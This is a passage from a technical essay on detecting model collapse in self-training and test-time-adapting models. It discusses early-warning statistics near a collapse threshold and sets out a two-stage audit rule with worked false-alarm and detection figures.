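Their own stability proof suggests the opposite. It shows that each round multiplies a small deviation from the even spread by (1 − β)α, which plays the role of φ and reaches 1 at the threshold. With 0.3% fresh data, φ is 0.90 when α is 0.9 and 0.99 when α is 0.99. In a system with random noise, autocorrelation and variance should therefore rise before the jump. Boettiger and Hastings's *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) says the same of transcritical bifurcations, which Truong and Truong use to derive the time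 to collapse. Truong and Truong's experiments focus on the jump's size, reversibility and speed, so they do not settle whether autocorrelation and variance rise before it.

There are two better reasons to expect little warning. First, the collapsed state is also stable near the threshold, so a large random disturbance could push the system into it before it crosses the threshold. Second, the system may start beyond the threshold, leaving no gradual approach to detect. In Truong and Truong's account of language models retrained on their own text, α is 1/*T*, where *T* is the sampling temperature. Temperatures below 1 favour likely words. With 5% fresh data, any temperature below 0.95 puts the model past the threshold from the first generation. Tent on severe fog may also start beyond the threshold.

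The measurements are also difficult in practice. Ten generations are too few to estimate a trend in autocorrelation. An adapting classifier supplies thousands of updates, but smoothing and images sorted by class both raise autocorrelation without any drift. SAR's moving average keeps 90% of its previous value, so its autocorrelation would be 0.9 even if the batch entropies were independent.

### A two-stage rule

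Since cheap signals react to harmless changes and labels are expensive, it makes sense to use the signals to trigger an audit instead of an alarm. Suppose the operator compares the label shares of the adapting model with those of a frozen reference model after every window of 100 updates, and sets the threshold so that 5% of healthy windows exceed it. As before, collapse begins in one window in 1,000, and the signal exceeds the threshold in 95% of those windows.

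When the signal exceeds the threshold, people label 250 random inputs from that window. As before, this audit wrongly fails about 5% of healthy models and catches about 80% of those whose error has risen from 10% to 15%. The table compares ways of using the audit, with figures per 1,000 windows.

| What follows the signal | Labels | False alarms | Collapses caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
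| Immediate alarm | 0 | 50 | 95% | 2% |
| Alarm if 250 labels fail | 12,700 | 2.5 | 76% | 23% |
| Alarm if 250 labels fail, then a fresh 250 | 13,500 | 0.12 | 61% | 83% |
| Alarm if 767 labels fail a stricter test | 39,000 | 0.05 | 86% | 94% |

The second sample adds few labels because few models fail the first. Auditing every window would take 250,000 labels. The stricter test in the last row has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per audit and detects 90% of rises to 15%. Over about 50 audits, its chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. If the signal that triggers audits caught only half of the collapses, 72% of the alarms in the third row would still be correct, but about two thirds of the collapses would be missed.

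Confirming an alarm with a second result takes time. In the earlier example, accuracy fell to 85% at update 5,200, and an audit run every 1,000 updates produced its result at update 6,400, a detection delay of 1,200 updates. If the signal responds by update 5,300 and each round of labelling takes 400 updates, the first result arrives at update 5,700 and the second at update 6,100, which reduces the delay to 900 updates.

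An audit can also waste an early warning. If the predicted labels begin to narrow before error rises, the audit will find a healthy error rate and clear the model. A usable rule therefore has to say what happens next:

1. If the model fails both samples, raise the alarm.
2. If it passes but the signal stays high, pause the updates or audit again after 500 more.
3. If it passes again, treat the change as benign for now and measure the signal from its new level. Keep comparing audits with the error measured before deployment.
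4. Audit every 5,000 updates even if the signal is silent.

Step 3 prevents a new camera from triggering an audit in every window. It also allows a slow decline to shift the signal's baseline, so the audits must keep their original baseline. Step 4 adds about 5,000 labels per 1,000 windows and covers failures that the signal misses, such as a model whose answers become arbitrary while its label shares stay balanced.

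Benign shifts can cause false alarms. If a new camera raises error from 10% to 12%, the model is within a five-point tolerance, but it will fail a single audit of 250 labels about 31% of the time and two in a row about 10% of the time. An operator who cannot accept that rate can test whether error exceeds 15% instead, but this requires a longer delay or a larger audit.

The 5% false-alarm rate for the easily measured signal has to be measured on the complete system, with its updates switched on, using data that people have checked. Han and Qu recommend such a control for any deployed monitor, and it should include harmless changes such as a new camera. If 60 independent runs produce no false alarms, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of such runs would produce one.
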